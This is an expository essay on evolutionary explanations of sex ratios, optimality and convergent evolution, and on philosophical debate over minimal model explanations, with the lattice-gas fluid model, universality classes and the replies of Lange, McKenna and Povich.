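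The resources parents put into raising children may also explain why slightly more boys than girls are born. Sober describes how the physician John Arbuthnot found in 1710 that London had christened more boys than girls in each of 82 years. Arbuthnot credited divine providence with making up for the higher death rate of males. A boy who dies in infancy uses fewer of his parents' resources than one who grows up. If boys die more often than girls while their parents are still supporting them, the average newborn boy uses fewer resources than the average newborn girl, and on Fisher's theory selection then favours having slightly more boys. Deaths after independence have no such effect, because the parents are no longer supporting the child.

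Fisher doesn't mention genes in any of these steps. He had no evidence that genes for the sex ratio existed, and his argument would hold whether a mutation altered the ratio by acting on sperm, eggs or embryos. The argument does require some inherited variation in the ratio parents produce, because selection can't change the ratio without it. This requirement limits what the argument explains in mammals, where about half of a male's sperm carry an X chromosome and half a Y, which already produces roughly equal numbers of daughters and sons. Fisher's argument may explain why selection has kept that arrangement, but not how mammals came to have it.

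### When brothers compete

Fisher also assumed that sons compete for mates with the whole population. In 1967 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out what happens when they don't. Some parasitic wasps lay their eggs in a host such as a caterpillar. The young hatch and mate with one another there, and the fertilized females fly off to find new hosts. If only one mother has laid eggs in a host, her sons compete only with each other, and she does best by having just enough sons to fertilize her daughters.

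With two mothers per host the best choice is less obvious. Sober gives an example in which an "even" mother has five sons and five daughters, while a "biased" mother has one son and nine daughters. Each daughter then has ten young. If one mother of each type shares a host, their 14 daughters have 140 young. We can credit half of each grandchild to its father's mother and half to its mother's mother. The even mother has five of the six sons and five of the 14 daughters, so she gets 58.3 + 25 = 83.3. The other combinations work in the same way:

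| Grandchildren credited to | When sharing with an even mother | When sharing with a biased mother |
|---|---|---|
| An even mother | 50 | 83.3 |
| A biased mother | 56.7 | 90 |

In a mixed host, the even mother gets 83.3 and the biased one 56.7. But a wasp does better by being biased whichever type her partner is. With an even partner she gets 56.7 instead of 50, and with a biased partner she gets 90 instead of 83.3. If mothers share hosts at random, the biased type therefore spreads, even though it does worse than the even type in every host they share. Taylor's proof still holds inside each host, but doing better than a neighbour no longer guarantees doing better than the population average.

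The stable proportion of sons for n mothers per host is (n − 1)/2n, which is a quarter for two mothers, a third for three and three-eighths for four. We can check the figure for two mothers who lay eight eggs each. If both have two sons and six daughters, each son mates with three females on average, so each mother has a share in 12 broods, six through her daughters and six through her sons. If one of them switches to three sons and five daughters, her total falls to 11.6, and if she switches to one son and seven daughters, it falls to 11.3.

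As n grows, the formula approaches one half, so Fisher's result is a special case of Hamilton's. For a single mother it gives no sons, which in practice means as few as possible. Taylor mentions mites that hatch and mate inside their mother and have extremely few males. He also reports that, as the formula predicts, the observed sex ratio in wasps moves towards equality when more mothers share a host.

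In these cases the mating system changes the outcome and the genes still don't matter, but in other cases they do. Fisher's accounting assumes that a gene can reach grandchildren equally well through sons and daughters. A gene on the Y chromosome passes only through sons, so it gains if its carrier has only sons, even when males are already common. Frank, a biologist who studied sex ratios for much of the 1980s, notes in a book review that some parts of a genome often distort the sex ratio while others suppress the distorters. To predict the ratio in such a species, a biologist has to know where the genes are.

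### Optimality models

The best sex of offspring for a parent to produce depends on what other parents produce. When the best choice doesn't depend on others, biologists can use a simpler optimality model. As Rice describes it, the modeller lists the possible strategies, chooses a quantity that selection is supposed to maximize or minimize, and writes down how that quantity depends on the strategy. To explain a real trait, the modeller must also assume that evolution will reach the best strategy available.

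For example, G. A. Parker's 1978 model of dung flies predicts how long a male should copulate. Females mate with several males, and when two males mate with the same female, the second fertilizes about 80% of the eggs. A male therefore guards his mate before looking for another. A full cycle consists of the time spent copulating plus an average of 156 minutes for guarding and searching. Longer copulation fertilizes more eggs, but each extra minute adds fewer than the one before and delays the next mating. The male does best to stop when another minute would fertilize fewer eggs than he averages per minute over the whole cycle.

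Parker's model predicted 41 minutes, and the observed average was 36. The five-minute gap may exist because selection had only a weak effect on the last few minutes, since small departures from a maximum usually make little difference. The agreement is stronger evidence for the model because Parker took the search time and the fertilization curve from observations and experiments, rather than adjusting them to match the observed average.

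Like Fisher's argument, the model omits genetics entirely. It also contains idealizations, which Rice lists. Modellers commonly treat the population as infinite, which removes chance fluctuations in a trait's frequency. They assume that offspring inherit the parent's strategy perfectly and that the environment never changes. They use smooth curves for irregular relations, include strategies that perhaps no animal ever followed, and assume that selection maximizes one quantity when survival and reproduction depend on many.

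Ross, in *Explanation in Biology*, divides an optimality explanation into an assumption that selection favours the more advantageous trait and an argument, often mathematical, that the trait in question is the more advantageous one. For example, some cicadas emerge from the ground every 13 or 17 years, both prime numbers. If they emerged every 12 years, a predator that became common every four years could meet them each time. With a 13-year cycle, it would meet them only once in 52 years. This arithmetic is correct, but it does not show that cicadas ever faced such predators. Ross notes that philosophers often assume a trait evolved because it was advantageous, although this claim needs careful justification.

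### Can genetics keep a population from its optimum?

Selection doesn't always produce the best trait available, even in a large population and a constant environment. People with one copy of the sickle-cell variant of a haemoglobin gene have some protection against malaria, but two copies cause a serious disease. Where malaria is common, having exactly one copy is best. But a population can't consist entirely of such people, because on average a quarter of the children of two carriers inherit two copies and another quarter inherit none. When a trait depends on several genes, reproduction can also break up the best combinations in every generation.

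In work that began in the 1980s, the mathematical biologists Ilan Eshel and Marcus Feldman addressed this difficulty by separating two timescales. In the short term, selection changes the frequencies of existing gene variants, and the population may settle far from the optimum. In the long term, new mutations keep arising. Most disappear, but occasionally one spreads and moves the population to a new equilibrium.

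Eshel and Feldman showed that under many genetic systems, including ones where genes interact and recombine, long-term change tends towards a local optimum. A rare new mutation can become established if it moves the population's average trait closer to that optimum, but fails if it moves the average further away. In the sickle-cell case, a variant that gave the same protection whether a person had one copy or two, without causing the disease, would spread and end the compromise.

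The result assumes that the population is large, so that chance plays little part in which established variants survive. Mutations must be rare enough for the population to settle between them, but over time some must change the trait in the right direction. The best trait must also stay the same throughout. Inheritance has to be fair, which excludes the sex-ratio distorters that Frank mentions.

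Within those limits, the result gives modellers a reason to leave out genetic detail. It doesn't guarantee that separate lineages will converge. A local optimum is only better than its neighbours, so two populations that start in different places may reach different optima. The result also doesn't set a time limit, so a population that biologists observe today may still be evolving towards an optimum.

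### Different mutations in the same genes

The haemoglobin of high-altitude birds shows how a trait can be predictable even when its molecular basis is not. Thin air makes it harder for blood to pick up oxygen in the lungs, and haemoglobin that binds oxygen more tightly can help. Biologists compared 28 pairs of birds, each with a highland species or population and a lowland relative. They purified the haemoglobin and measured the oxygen pressure at which it was half full. In 22 pairs, the main form of haemoglobin bound oxygen significantly more tightly in the highland member.

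In 1983 the biochemist Max Perutz predicted that adaptations of this kind would usually come from a few amino acid replacements at key positions in the protein. If so, the same replacements should recur in different lineages. The researchers sequenced the haemoglobin genes, identified the replacements that had occurred more than once, and tested their effects using natural and engineered proteins. Repeated replacements at only four positions contributed to the tighter binding. In most cases, the tighter binding came from replacements that occurred in only one lineage or from repeated ones outside Perutz's key positions.

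The birds were much more alike in how their haemoglobin worked. Haemoglobin can bind oxygen more tightly because its own attraction for oxygen has increased, or because it has become less sensitive to substances in the blood that weaken binding. The first change explained nearly all the differences between highland and lowland birds. Most birds also make a second, minor form of haemoglobin that binds oxygen more tightly than the main one. Highland birds could have adapted by making more of it, but they showed no consistent tendency to.

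The researchers then tested why the same replacements don't recur more often. A replacement at position 83 of one of haemoglobin's protein chains had tightened binding in several highland hummingbirds and in a small songbird, the black-throated flowerpiercer. They reconstructed the haemoglobin of extinct ancestors and introduced the replacement into each. It tightened binding in the ancestor of hummingbirds and in the ancestor of the flowerpiercers they studied, but had no detectable effect in two much older proteins, one of them from the common ancestor of all living birds. The same mutation can therefore be useful in one lineage but not in another, depending on which other changes have already accumulated.

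The birds in this comparison came from the Andes, but Jay Storz and colleagues later found the same pattern in birds from other mountain ranges (University of Nebraska–Lincoln, 2018). However, these studies concern different mutations in the same small set of genes. They compared haemoglobins, so they could only detect changes in the genes that make haemoglobin.

### How often evolution uses the same gene

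Conte, Arnegard and colleagues (2012), in *The probability of genetic parallelism and convergence in natural populations*, avoided this problem by excluding traits of single proteins. They found 1,612 papers on parallel or convergent evolution that dealt with genes, but only 25 met their conditions. Among other things, the trait had to belong to the whole organism and have evolved repeatedly in the wild, and biologists had to have known about the repeated evolution before they looked for the genes.

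For each pair of lineages, Conte and colleagues calculated how far the genetic contributions overlapped. If one gene accounts for 60% of the change in one species and 80% in another, and the two species share none of the other genes involved, the overlap is the smaller figure, 60%. They analysed studies in which researchers had crossed animals or plants and searched the whole genome for the genes involved separately from studies in which researchers had tested only genes they already suspected.

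| | Genetic crosses | Suspected genes |
|---|---|---|
| Average overlap | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Populations with the same recent ancestor | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Populations with different ancestral forms | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Predicted for the youngest splits | about 0.8 | about 0.8 |
| Predicted for splits about 100 million years ago | about 0.1 | about 0.4 |

The figures for suspected genes are probably too high, because researchers are less likely to publish a test in which the suspected gene plays no part. The figures from crosses also have weaknesses, because some crosses identified only a stretch of chromosome, which Conte and colleagues counted as a single gene. The decline with age is statistically significant, but the correlation is weak (−0.25) and based on few studies. A recent review, *Identifying the Degree of Gene Reuse During Repeated Adaptation*, also concludes from later work that reuse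 decreases as lineages diverge.

We would expect an overlap of 0.32 if a trait were equally likely to evolve through any of about three genes. Often many more genes could produce the trait. For example, nine enzymes help make a common group of flower pigments. Researchers had found 37 spontaneous mutations affecting the intensity of flower colour in the genes for five of these enzymes, and another 32 in genes that regulate them. Yet all seven evolved differences in intensity that they had traced between wild plants came from changes in regulatory genes. The chance of this would have been about one in 200 if the evolved changes had been a random sample of the spontaneous mutations.

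Selection explains part of the bias. Suppose two identical populations in identical environments could each acquire any one of n beneficial mutations. If all the mutations were equally likely to spread, the two populations would acquire the same one with probability 1/n. But more beneficial mutations are more likely to spread, and under fairly general conditions this raises the average probability to 2/(n + 1). With nine possible mutations, the probability is one in five instead of one in nine. The formula holds for almost any distribution of benefits among the mutations, so biologists can partly predict how often the genetic details will coincide without knowing those details.

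Related populations may also draw on the same inherited variants. Threespine sticklebacks have repeatedly lost most of their armour plates after colonizing fresh water, and every known case of this loss from fully plated ancestors involves the gene *Eda*. The marine population they came from probably already carried the variant responsible. A genetic explanation of plate loss in sticklebacks therefore covers as many cases as an explanation by selection, but it doesn't explain why the loss keeps happening in fresh water and not in the sea.

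Distantly related species also sometimes evolve the same trait through the same gene. The African and South American electric fishes both have altered versions of one sodium channel gene, with changes in the same functional regions of the protein. Biologists therefore can't assume that a trait has different genetic causes just because it evolved independently.

Biologists also cannot infer a shared trait from shared genetic changes. *Adaptive molecular convergence is pervasive across deep time*, a recent study of jellyfish and their relatives, found more molecular convergence than expected by chance across lineages separated for up to 650 million years. Overall, convergence was no greater between species that had independently evolved eyes or upright colonies, or had independently lost the free-swimming jellyfish stage, than between other species. It should have been greater if it mainly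 reflected those shared traits. Such a broad comparison could easily miss a few genes that affect one trait, so the finding is compatible with the gene reuse that Conte and colleagues measured. But it suggests that much molecular convergence has causes other than the visible traits biologists usually try to explain.

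## What did Batterman and Rice say makes an unrealistic model explanatory?

Scientists explain the behaviour of real fluids with the Ising model, which contains no molecules, and that of real animals with optimality models, which commonly assume an infinite population. Many philosophers think such models explain because they get the important features right and are wrong only about the rest. In *Minimal Model Explanations*, Batterman and Rice (2014) argued that this account leaves out most of the explanation. They call a very simple, unrealistic model minimal if it still reproduces the large-scale behaviour of many real systems.

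### Accuracy and explanation

Batterman and Rice oppose what they call the common features account, which holds that a model explains because it accurately represents the relevant features of its target, the real system it is about. Defenders of the account disagree about which features are relevant. David Kaplan and Carl Craver, who write about neuroscience, want the variables in a model to correspond to the parts and activities of a real mechanism. Michael Strevens wants a model to represent the causes that make a difference, and he tolerates falsehoods about everything else. Putnam's explanation of the peg fits this kind of account, since it gets the size right and the rigidity nearly right.

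Batterman and Rice accept that a model needs some accuracy, since one that had nothing in common with water would be unlikely to behave like it. But they deny that this accuracy makes the model explanatory. Knowing that a model and a fluid share three features doesn't explain why those three are enough to make them behave alike despite their many other differences.

### A gas on a grid

Batterman and Rice's main example is the lattice gas, a computer model of a fluid. Its particles sit on the points of a flat grid in which every point has six nearest neighbours. Each particle carries an arrow in one of the six directions, which represents its momentum. Goldenfeld and Kadanoff (1999), in *Simple Lessons from Complexity*, describe the rules as a square dance with two calls that repeat in turn. At "promenade", every particle moves one point along its arrow. At "swing your partner", all the arrows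 at any point where they cancel out turn by 60 degrees.

When an eastbound particle meets a westbound one, their arrows cancel, so both turn by 60 degrees and leave in opposite directions along a different line of the grid. Three particles whose arrows point 120 degrees apart also turn. A particle that arrives alone keeps going straight. Collisions don't create or destroy particles. They also conserve momentum, because arrows that added up to zero before a collision still do afterwards.

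Real molecules move in three dimensions, in any direction and at many speeds, and they attract one another. The particles of the lattice gas do none of this. But when physicists average the arrows over regions containing many particles, the averages behave like the flow of a fluid. In *On two levels*, Kadanoff put a simulation of the gas flowing past a cylinder next to a photograph of smoke in a wind tunnel, and both show a trail of swirls behind the cylinder. The comparison is only rough, because the pattern of such a flow depends on its Reynolds number (speed times size divided by viscosity), which was about 300 in the photograph and 100 in the simulation.

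A straight channel allows a more exact test. In a steady flow, the force pushing each thin layer of fluid along must balance the drag from the layers on either side. This makes the speed follow a parabola across the channel. If the speed in the middle is 1, the speed at a fraction s of the way to the wall is

speed = 1 − s²

The fluid halfway from the center to the wall therefore moves at 75% of the top speed, and the fluid nine-tenths of the way moves at 19%. In *A Poiseuille Viscometer for Lattice Gas Automata*, Kadanoff, McNamara and Zanetti pushed the lattice gas along a channel with a uniform force and found that its momentum agreed well with the parabola.

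Water and honey also have the same parabola when they flow smoothly, but their top speeds differ because honey is thousands of times more viscous. The model is therefore supposed to explain the shape of the flow and the form of the equations behind it, the Navier-Stokes equations. The viscosity of a particular fluid does depend on its molecules.

### Three questions that a list leaves open

Goldenfeld and Kadanoff trace the fluid equations to three ideas. Particles affect only nearby particles (locality). Particles and momentum move around but never disappear (conservation). And a fluid has no preferred direction (symmetry). They write that the square dance behaves like a fluid "simply because its steps obey the three fundamental ...".

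A defender of the common features account could stop there. Batterman and Rice think that the list leaves three questions open:

- Why does fluid behaviour require these features?
- Why do all the other details, including those the model omits or misstates, make no difference to it?
- Why do such different fluids have these features in common?

They start with the question about the other details. They consider a space of every possible fluid, real or invented, including the lattice gas, and work out how varying the small-scale make-up affects large-scale behaviour. If a great many of these systems have the same large-scale behaviour, they form a universality class, and the details that differ among them don't matter to that behaviour. This also identifies the features that do matter, which are those that remain when everything that can vary has varied. The lattice gas explains the behaviour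 of water because both belong to the class, and a physicist can study whichever member is easiest to handle.

Batterman and Rice model this procedure on the renormalization group, which sorts magnets by the fixed point they flow to. The lattice gas was built with a similar aim. Boghosian writes in *Lattice Gases and Cellular Automata* that its designers wanted to invent small-scale dynamics in the same universality class as a real fluid.

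### How much of this has anyone shown?

Much of the argument is hypothetical. Batterman and Rice ask the reader to suppose that we could survey the space of fluids and find the boundary of the class, and they describe what we would then know. Physicists have derived results for only parts of that space.

In *Lattice Gas Hydrodynamics in Two and Three Dimensions*, Frisch, d'Humières and colleagues (1987) derived the fluid equations from the exact rules for a whole family of lattice gases. They had to assume slow flow and average over large distances. These limits remove some obvious differences from a real fluid, including the effect of the grid on a moving gas. Water in a cup behaves the same on a smoothly moving train as on the platform, but outside these limits a lattice gas behaves differently when it moves relative to its grid.

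*Cellular automaton fluids 1* derives slightly modified Navier-Stokes equations for lattice gases with the Chapman-Enskog expansion, a method physicists had long applied to thin gases of ordinary molecules. The same method therefore leads from two very different small-scale descriptions to nearly the same equations. This is close to what Batterman and Rice ask for, though neither derivation uses the RG. Liquid water is harder to treat this way because its molecules are always interacting, and the case for putting it in the class rests largely on its flowing as the equations predict.

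### A square grid gives the wrong fluid

Some small-scale details of the lattice gas matter a great deal. In the 1970s, before anyone tried a hexagonal grid, Hardy, de Pazzis and Pomeau built a lattice gas on a square one. Its particles move in four directions, and two that meet head-on leave at right angles to their old paths. Although this gas is local and conserves both particles and momentum, it models fluids poorly and produces square eddies.

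The grid's shape will affect the flow unless two sums are the same for every line through a grid point, whichever way the line points. Each possible one-step move would carry a particle some distance along the line. One sum adds the squares of these distances, and the other adds their fourth powers.

| | Square grid, second powers | Square grid, fourth powers | Hexagonal grid, second powers | Hexagonal grid, fourth powers |
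|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line along a grid direction | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.25 |
| Line midway between two grid directions | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2.25 |

The pressure in the gas depends on the second powers, so the square grid gets the pressure right. Viscosity and the way a flow carries its own momentum depend on the fourth powers, and for those the square grid treats the diagonal differently from the sides. An even earlier square-grid model, which Kadanoff and Jack Swift devised in 1968, had a similar fault. Boghosian reports that its sound waves died away at different rates in different directions.

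A gas on a square grid can behave almost the same in every direction. Fahner (1991), in *A Multispeed Model for Lattice-Gas Hydrodynamics*, achieved this by letting the particles move at several speeds. This can work because, if we add diagonal moves to the grid and give each a quarter of the weight of a sideways move, the fourth powers add up to 3 in both rows.

The collision rule also matters. If the particles on a hexagonal grid collide only head-on, in pairs, the gas has four conserved quantities: the total number of particles and, along each of the grid's three lines, the number going one way minus the number going the other. A two-dimensional fluid should have only three, the number of particles and two components of momentum. Frisch and colleagues remove the extra one by adding three-way collisions, which the "swing your partner" rule includes. Physicists later found that the gas still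 has three other conserved quantities, which exist only because the particles hop from point to point, and showed that large amounts of them produce flows that no real fluid would have.

This is consistent with Batterman and Rice, who count symmetry and conservation among the features that matter. But the phrase "the details are irrelevant" seems careless without a list of the details that someone has checked. The example also supports their account in one way. Water has no preferred direction, while a hexagonal grid has six, so the gas and the water differ in symmetry at the small scale and match only after averaging. Nobody could have known by inspection that six directions would be enough and four would not. A physicist who merely listed "symmetry" as a common feature would have skipped the work of showing this, which was the hardest step.

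Batterman and Rice's answer to the remaining question, why different fluids share these features, seems weaker. Showing that nothing else affects the flow does not explain why the molecules of both water and air conserve momentum. They conserve it because the same laws of mechanics govern both, which we knew before anyone worked out which systems belong to a universality class. Marc Lange and Mark Povich have since argued, on related grounds, that the shared features explain the common behavior after all.

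### Extending the account to the sex ratio

Batterman and Rice apply the same reasoning to R. A. Fisher's model of the sex ratio. Real populations are finite, determine sex in different ways, and contain parents who differ in many respects. Batterman and Rice say the model explains the ratio because it and the real populations belong to one universality class, whose members evolve the same ratio despite their differences. The substitution cost, the number of daughters a parent gives up to raise one son, distinguishes the class. If parents can always exchange one daughter for one son, populations in the class evolve equal numbers of each. On the common features account, by contrast, the model explains the ratio because it correctly represents some causes that all these populations share.

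The comparison is useful, but biologists have no single procedure that does for populations what the RG does for magnets. They have no space of all possible populations, and no step they could repeat to see which differences shrink. The closest thing *Minimal Model Explanations* cites is the work of Eshel and Feldman, whose result justifies leaving out much genetic detail, but only under conditions such as fair inheritance.

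Biologists have found the limits of the class one case at a time. Hamilton showed that a different sex ratio evolves when brothers compete for mates, and genes on the Y chromosome also lead to a different ratio. In both cases a parent can still exchange one son for one daughter, so the substitution cost can't be the only feature that matters. A list that included the mating system and the rules of inheritance would be more accurate.

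Fisher's argument also shows by itself why most details don't matter. It rests on the fact that every child has one father and one mother, which is true however a species determines sex. A separate survey of possible populations would show the argument's limits, which are worth knowing, but it isn't obvious that the argument needs such a survey to be explanatory.

### Models that distort everything

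Since 2014, Rice has developed the account further in a series of articles and his book *Leveraging Distortions* (2021). Dizarlar divides Rice's position into three parts in *Distortions, Models and Universality* (2023).

Rice calls many models holistic distortions because he thinks their false assumptions run through all of the mathematics. He rejects, for these models, the view held by Strevens and others that we can divide a model into accurate parts, which represent the difference-makers, and inaccurate parts, which are harmless. Such models often misrepresent the difference-makers too, so one can't defend them by saying they are false only about things that don't matter.

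According to Rice, to explain something is to say what it depends on and what it doesn't, by stating how things would have been if some feature, causal or not, had been different.

Rice uses universality to explain why anyone should believe what a thoroughly false model implies about the real world. If the model and the real system belong to the same universality class, the pattern will depend on the same features in both, so scientists can apply what they learn from the model to the real system. In 2014 Batterman and Rice were trying to explain universality itself, but the later work also uses it to justify using idealized models in general.

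Rice answered four critics of the book in a 2022 reply, also titled *Leveraging Distortions*. Jay Odenbaugh had argued that the supposedly distorted models can be repaired. He discussed the Hardy-Weinberg model, which predicts what share of individuals carry no, one or two copies of a gene variant. If the variant makes up 10% of all copies of the gene, then 81% of individuals should have none, 18% should have one and 1% should have two. The model assumes random mating, an infinite population and no natural selection. Rice replied that adding selection or making the population finite destroys the equilibrium that biologists use the model to understand.

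Rice is right that the exact equilibrium disappears, but the effect may be small. In a randomly mating population of 10,000, chance alone would almost always leave the share with one copy between 17% and 19%. So we can estimate the error from assuming an infinite population separately from the model's other assumptions, which looks very much like the division into parts that Rice says is impossible. His argument is stronger for models whose assumptions nobody knows how to relax one at a time.

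Odenbaugh also pointed out that the lattice gas contains causes, since its particles move and collide. Rice answered that these causes play "almost no role" in the explanation, because very different particles and collisions would have produced the same flow. This holds only within limits, since some changes to the collisions produce the wrong flow, as the square grid shows.

### How to tell what belongs to a class

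Universality can justify using a model only if we can find out which systems belong to the same class. Jennifer Jhun questioned Rice about this using two made-up models of lifetime income. In one, income depends only on a person's years of education, and in the other it also depends on the parents' education. Rice says that whether the two models belong to the same class is an empirical question. They do if the parents' education makes no difference to the pattern of interest. If it does, only the fuller model belongs with the real cases.

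That answer is sensible, but it makes membership in a class depend on facts that the model was supposed to help us discover. An economist who already knows that the parents' education makes no difference needs little more reassurance about leaving it out. A physicist using the RG, by contrast, can calculate that a quantity shrinks without having measured its effect in any real magnet.

Dizarlar has a related worry that if any shared pattern is enough to define a universality class, such classes are too easy to find, especially for models that have no particular real system as their target. He also objects that Rice lets scientists appeal to universality without explaining why it occurs. Rice replies that scientists have to show why the differences between systems don't matter only if they want to explain why a pattern is universal. For other explanations, it is enough to show that the differences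 don't matter. This rule is reasonable, but it means that much of the later account requires less than the 2014 paper did. That paper offered more than a list of common features because it required a reason why the differences don't matter.

### Flocks and sandpiles

Rice (2022), in *Modeling Multiscale Patterns*, applies the account to active matter, which means collections of things that propel themselves, such as birds, fish and bacteria. Much of the research starts from a model that Tamás Vicsek and colleagues published in 1995. Point particles move across a plane at constant speed. At each step, every particle takes the average direction of its neighbours within a fixed radius, plus a random error. The particles all end up moving in the same direction when they are crowded and the errors are small, but they move in random directions when the errors are large. The order parameter is the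 average velocity, which is close to zero in the disordered state and close to one (in units of a particle's speed) in the ordered state.

Physicists have since studied many variants of the model. In one, each particle follows a fixed number of neighbours, however far away they are, instead of all those within a radius. Hugues Chaté and colleagues found that this variant belongs to the same universality class as the original. According to the research that Rice draws on, membership in the class requires self-propulsion with local alignment, a constant number of particles, and an ordered state in which the particles settle on a common direction that isn't imposed from outside. How a bird or a bacterium powers itself doesn't affect membership.

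Rice uses this to argue against explaining every pattern by a common cause. Suppose one system shows a pattern because of features A and B, another because of C and D, and a third because of E and F. Philosophers who favour common causes expect that describing these features more and more abstractly will reveal something the three systems share. Rice replies that it may reveal nothing useful, and that further features, G and H, which belong to each system as a whole, may explain the pattern. His abstract case is coherent, but the flocking model is an awkward example of it, because "each individual turns towards its neighbours" looks like both a rather abstract description of what birds and bacteria do and a cause.

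His other example is the sandpile model of Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld. A computer drops grains one at a time onto a grid. A site with too many grains topples and passes some to its neighbours, which may topple in turn. The resulting avalanches come in all sizes, and the frequency of each size follows a power law. Scientists have used such models for earthquakes and forest fires, though the forest-fire versions leave out wind, terrain, moisture and tree species.

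In 1991 S. S. Manna published a version in which a toppling site sends its grains to randomly chosen neighbours. He expected it to belong to the same universality class as the original, and it seems to on the most obvious measure, the exponent for avalanche size, which is about 1.28 in Manna's model and 1.29 in the original. But researchers who compared other exponents found clear differences, such as 1.37 against 1.06, and now put the two models in separate classes.

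Rice reports this history without treating it as a difficulty. It isn't one for the models, because anybody can run them again and measure another exponent. Physicists have fewer chances to check real systems. For wild midges, they have measured only a handful of exponents, and not all of them fit the predicted class.

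## Do such models explain by the features they share with real systems after all?

Marc Lange's *On "Minimal Model Explanations"* (2015) raised three objections to Batterman and Rice, and Travis McKenna's *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* (2021) answered them. Much of their disagreement comes from the difference between explaining how one system behaves and explaining why many systems behave alike.

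### Could the water explain the model?

Lange argues that if the lattice gas explains how water flows because both belong to the same universality class, then water should equally explain how the lattice gas flows. But scientists don't explain the behaviour of a simple model by pointing to a messy real system.

According to Lange, the model is special because it has the features responsible for the behaviour and none of the real system's complications, so it shows what those features produce by themselves (quoted in Rodriguez 2021, *Idealizations and Analogies*). This account fits Putnam's rigid peg better than the lattice gas, which has complications of its own, such as extra conserved quantities.

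McKenna replies that the objection is wrong about what is being explained. He thinks Batterman and Rice want to explain why many different systems behave alike, and that the explanation is the analysis used to work out which systems belong to the class. Since the model is not the explanation and the water's behaviour is not what is being explained, he sees no sense in asking why one has priority over the other.

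That is a fair answer when the thing to be explained is a pattern. But Batterman and Rice began by asking what makes a model explanatory, which suggests that they thought the model itself explained something. McKenna also allows that physicists can use the analysis to explain the behaviour of one particular fluid. He says they may then prefer to use the model for a contextual reason, such as ease of computation. But convenience doesn't give the model explanatory priority. A physicist who found it easier to film water than to run a simulation could use the water's flow to predict the lattice gas's flow, but the water wouldn't explain why the lattice gas flows as it does.

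Rodriguez describes how to explain the critical exponents of a single fluid. The fluid has three spatial dimensions and an order parameter with one component. Every critical phenomenon with those two features has the same exponents, so this fluid has them too. The explanation relies on two features of the fluid and a generalization about all systems that share them, not on the Ising model. Physicists may have used the model to calculate the exponents, but they could have used another member of the class. The common features account therefore seems right for one fluid, and Rodriguez accepts that it is enough there. McKenna's reply doesn't explain what part the model itself plays in such an explanation.

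### Is the fixed point a common feature?

Lange thinks Batterman and Rice's account may reduce to a common features account, because he counts flowing to the same fixed point as a feature that all members of a universality class share.

McKenna answers that Batterman and Rice ask both how accurate a model must be and what makes it explanatory. They define a common features account as one that gives the same answer to both questions. Flowing to the same fixed point may help answer the second, but a modeller can't use it to decide which parts of water to represent accurately. McKenna adds that citing the fixed point explains little without an account of how the analysis removes the details.

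The point about definitions settles little, because Lange could drop the label and still attribute the systems' similar behavior to something they share. The point about removing details matters more, as the coin toss and the bus wait illustrate. Saying that both flow to the bell curve comes close to restating that their sums look alike. Both also have a finite variance, a genuine common feature that one can establish without adding anything up. But that alone doesn't explain why the sums look alike when one distribution is symmetrical and the other lopsided. The calculation explains this by showing that each step shrinks the lopsidedness.

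Batterman gives a similar reply to Lange, who had cited Michael Fisher's remark that a good model is like a good caricature, which emphasizes the most important features of its subject. Batterman agrees that the model and the real system share these features, but asks why they are the important ones. Reutlinger (2016), in *Do Renormalization Group Explanations Conform to the Commonality Strategy?*, sides with Lange and argues that RG explanations work by identifying properties that very different systems have in common. If universality itself is what needs explaining, Batterman has the stronger argument, since naming dimension and symmetry does not explain why everything else is irrelevant.

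### Explaining the premises

Batterman and Rice also want to know why different fluids share locality, conservation and symmetry. Lange objects that an explanation doesn't have to explain its own premises. We can explain why a cup broke by saying that it fell on a stone floor, without explaining why the floor is stone.

McKenna thinks this objection is also wrong about what needs explaining. On his view, physicists must answer Batterman and Rice's three questions before they can use the lattice gas to explain any particular fluid. Until then, the resemblance between the model and the fluid might be a coincidence, and nobody would know how far to rely on it.

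This is a good reason to want the answers, but it is about whether to trust the model. Measuring Putnam's peg with callipers gives us reason to believe it is 15/16 of an inch wide, but the measurement is not part of the explanation for why the peg won't go through the round hole.

Lange's objection also applies to some of the questions better than to others. He seems right that a physicist can leave unanswered why water molecules conserve momentum, since that question is about a premise. But if we want to explain why water and honey flow alike despite their differences, an explanation that ignored why those differences don't affect the shape of their flow would leave out much of what we wanted to know.

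### Apples, tomatoes and bowling balls

Povich (2016), in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*, independently reached some of the same conclusions. He first argues that the RG alone can't answer the three questions, because it shows that details are irrelevant without showing why. He compares this to the cerebellum, which has more neurons than the cerebral cortex but appears to be irrelevant to consciousness. Knowing this doesn't tell us why. One theory is that the cerebellum integrates too little information.

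Povich makes the same complaint about the shared features. The RG may show that a class of fluids has no preferred direction, but it doesn't explain why they have none. Many liquid crystals do have one, because their rod-shaped molecules tend to line up. The ordinary Navier-Stokes equations don't describe these liquid crystals accurately. To find out why water and liquid crystals differ in this way, one has to study their molecules.

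Povich seems right about the shared features, but the cerebellum is a poor comparison for the irrelevant details. Doctors could learn that the cerebellum is irrelevant to consciousness by finding conscious people who lack one, but that wouldn't explain why. An RG calculation gives more information, because it shows that an eighth-power term in a magnet's energy shrinks at each step and how the rate depends on the number of dimensions. Povich concedes in a footnote that, for the lattice gas, the line between showing that a detail is irrelevant and showing why seems blurry. He and McKenna both write as if physicists had applied the RG to the lattice gas, but Frisch and colleagues derived its fluid equations by other methods.

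Povich next argues that a model can explain without answers to the three questions. Apples, tomatoes and bowling balls all roll down a ramp because they are roughly spherical. We can explain this without using the physics of colour to show why red and green apples both roll. We also don't need to know why such different things are all spherical, and there may be no reason.

Povich adds that Batterman himself reasoned this way about pain in 2000. Batterman imagined that physics had found the only two parameters that matter to pain in humans, reptiles and Martians. He took this to explain how such different creatures can all feel pain, without asking why they share those parameters. Povich also sees a regress. If a shared feature can't explain anything until someone has explained it, the same goes for whatever explains the feature, and nearly every explanation fails.

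Batterman and Rice could answer that rolling seems simple only because we already know which details don't matter. Suppose we ask why a glass marble and a much larger solid steel ball, released together, reach the bottom of a ramp together. Both are spheres, but so is a table-tennis ball, which takes longer. Ignoring air resistance, a ball that rolls without slipping has

acceleration = g sin θ / (1 + k)

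where g is the acceleration of free fall, θ is the angle of the ramp and k describes how far from the centre the ball's mass lies. For any uniform solid ball k is 2/5, so the marble and the steel ball both accelerate at 71% of g sin θ. For a thin hollow ball k is 2/3, which gives 60%. The ball's total mass and its radius cancel out during the derivation, so the derivation shows why they don't matter. It also shows that "spherical" was too short a list of the features that do.

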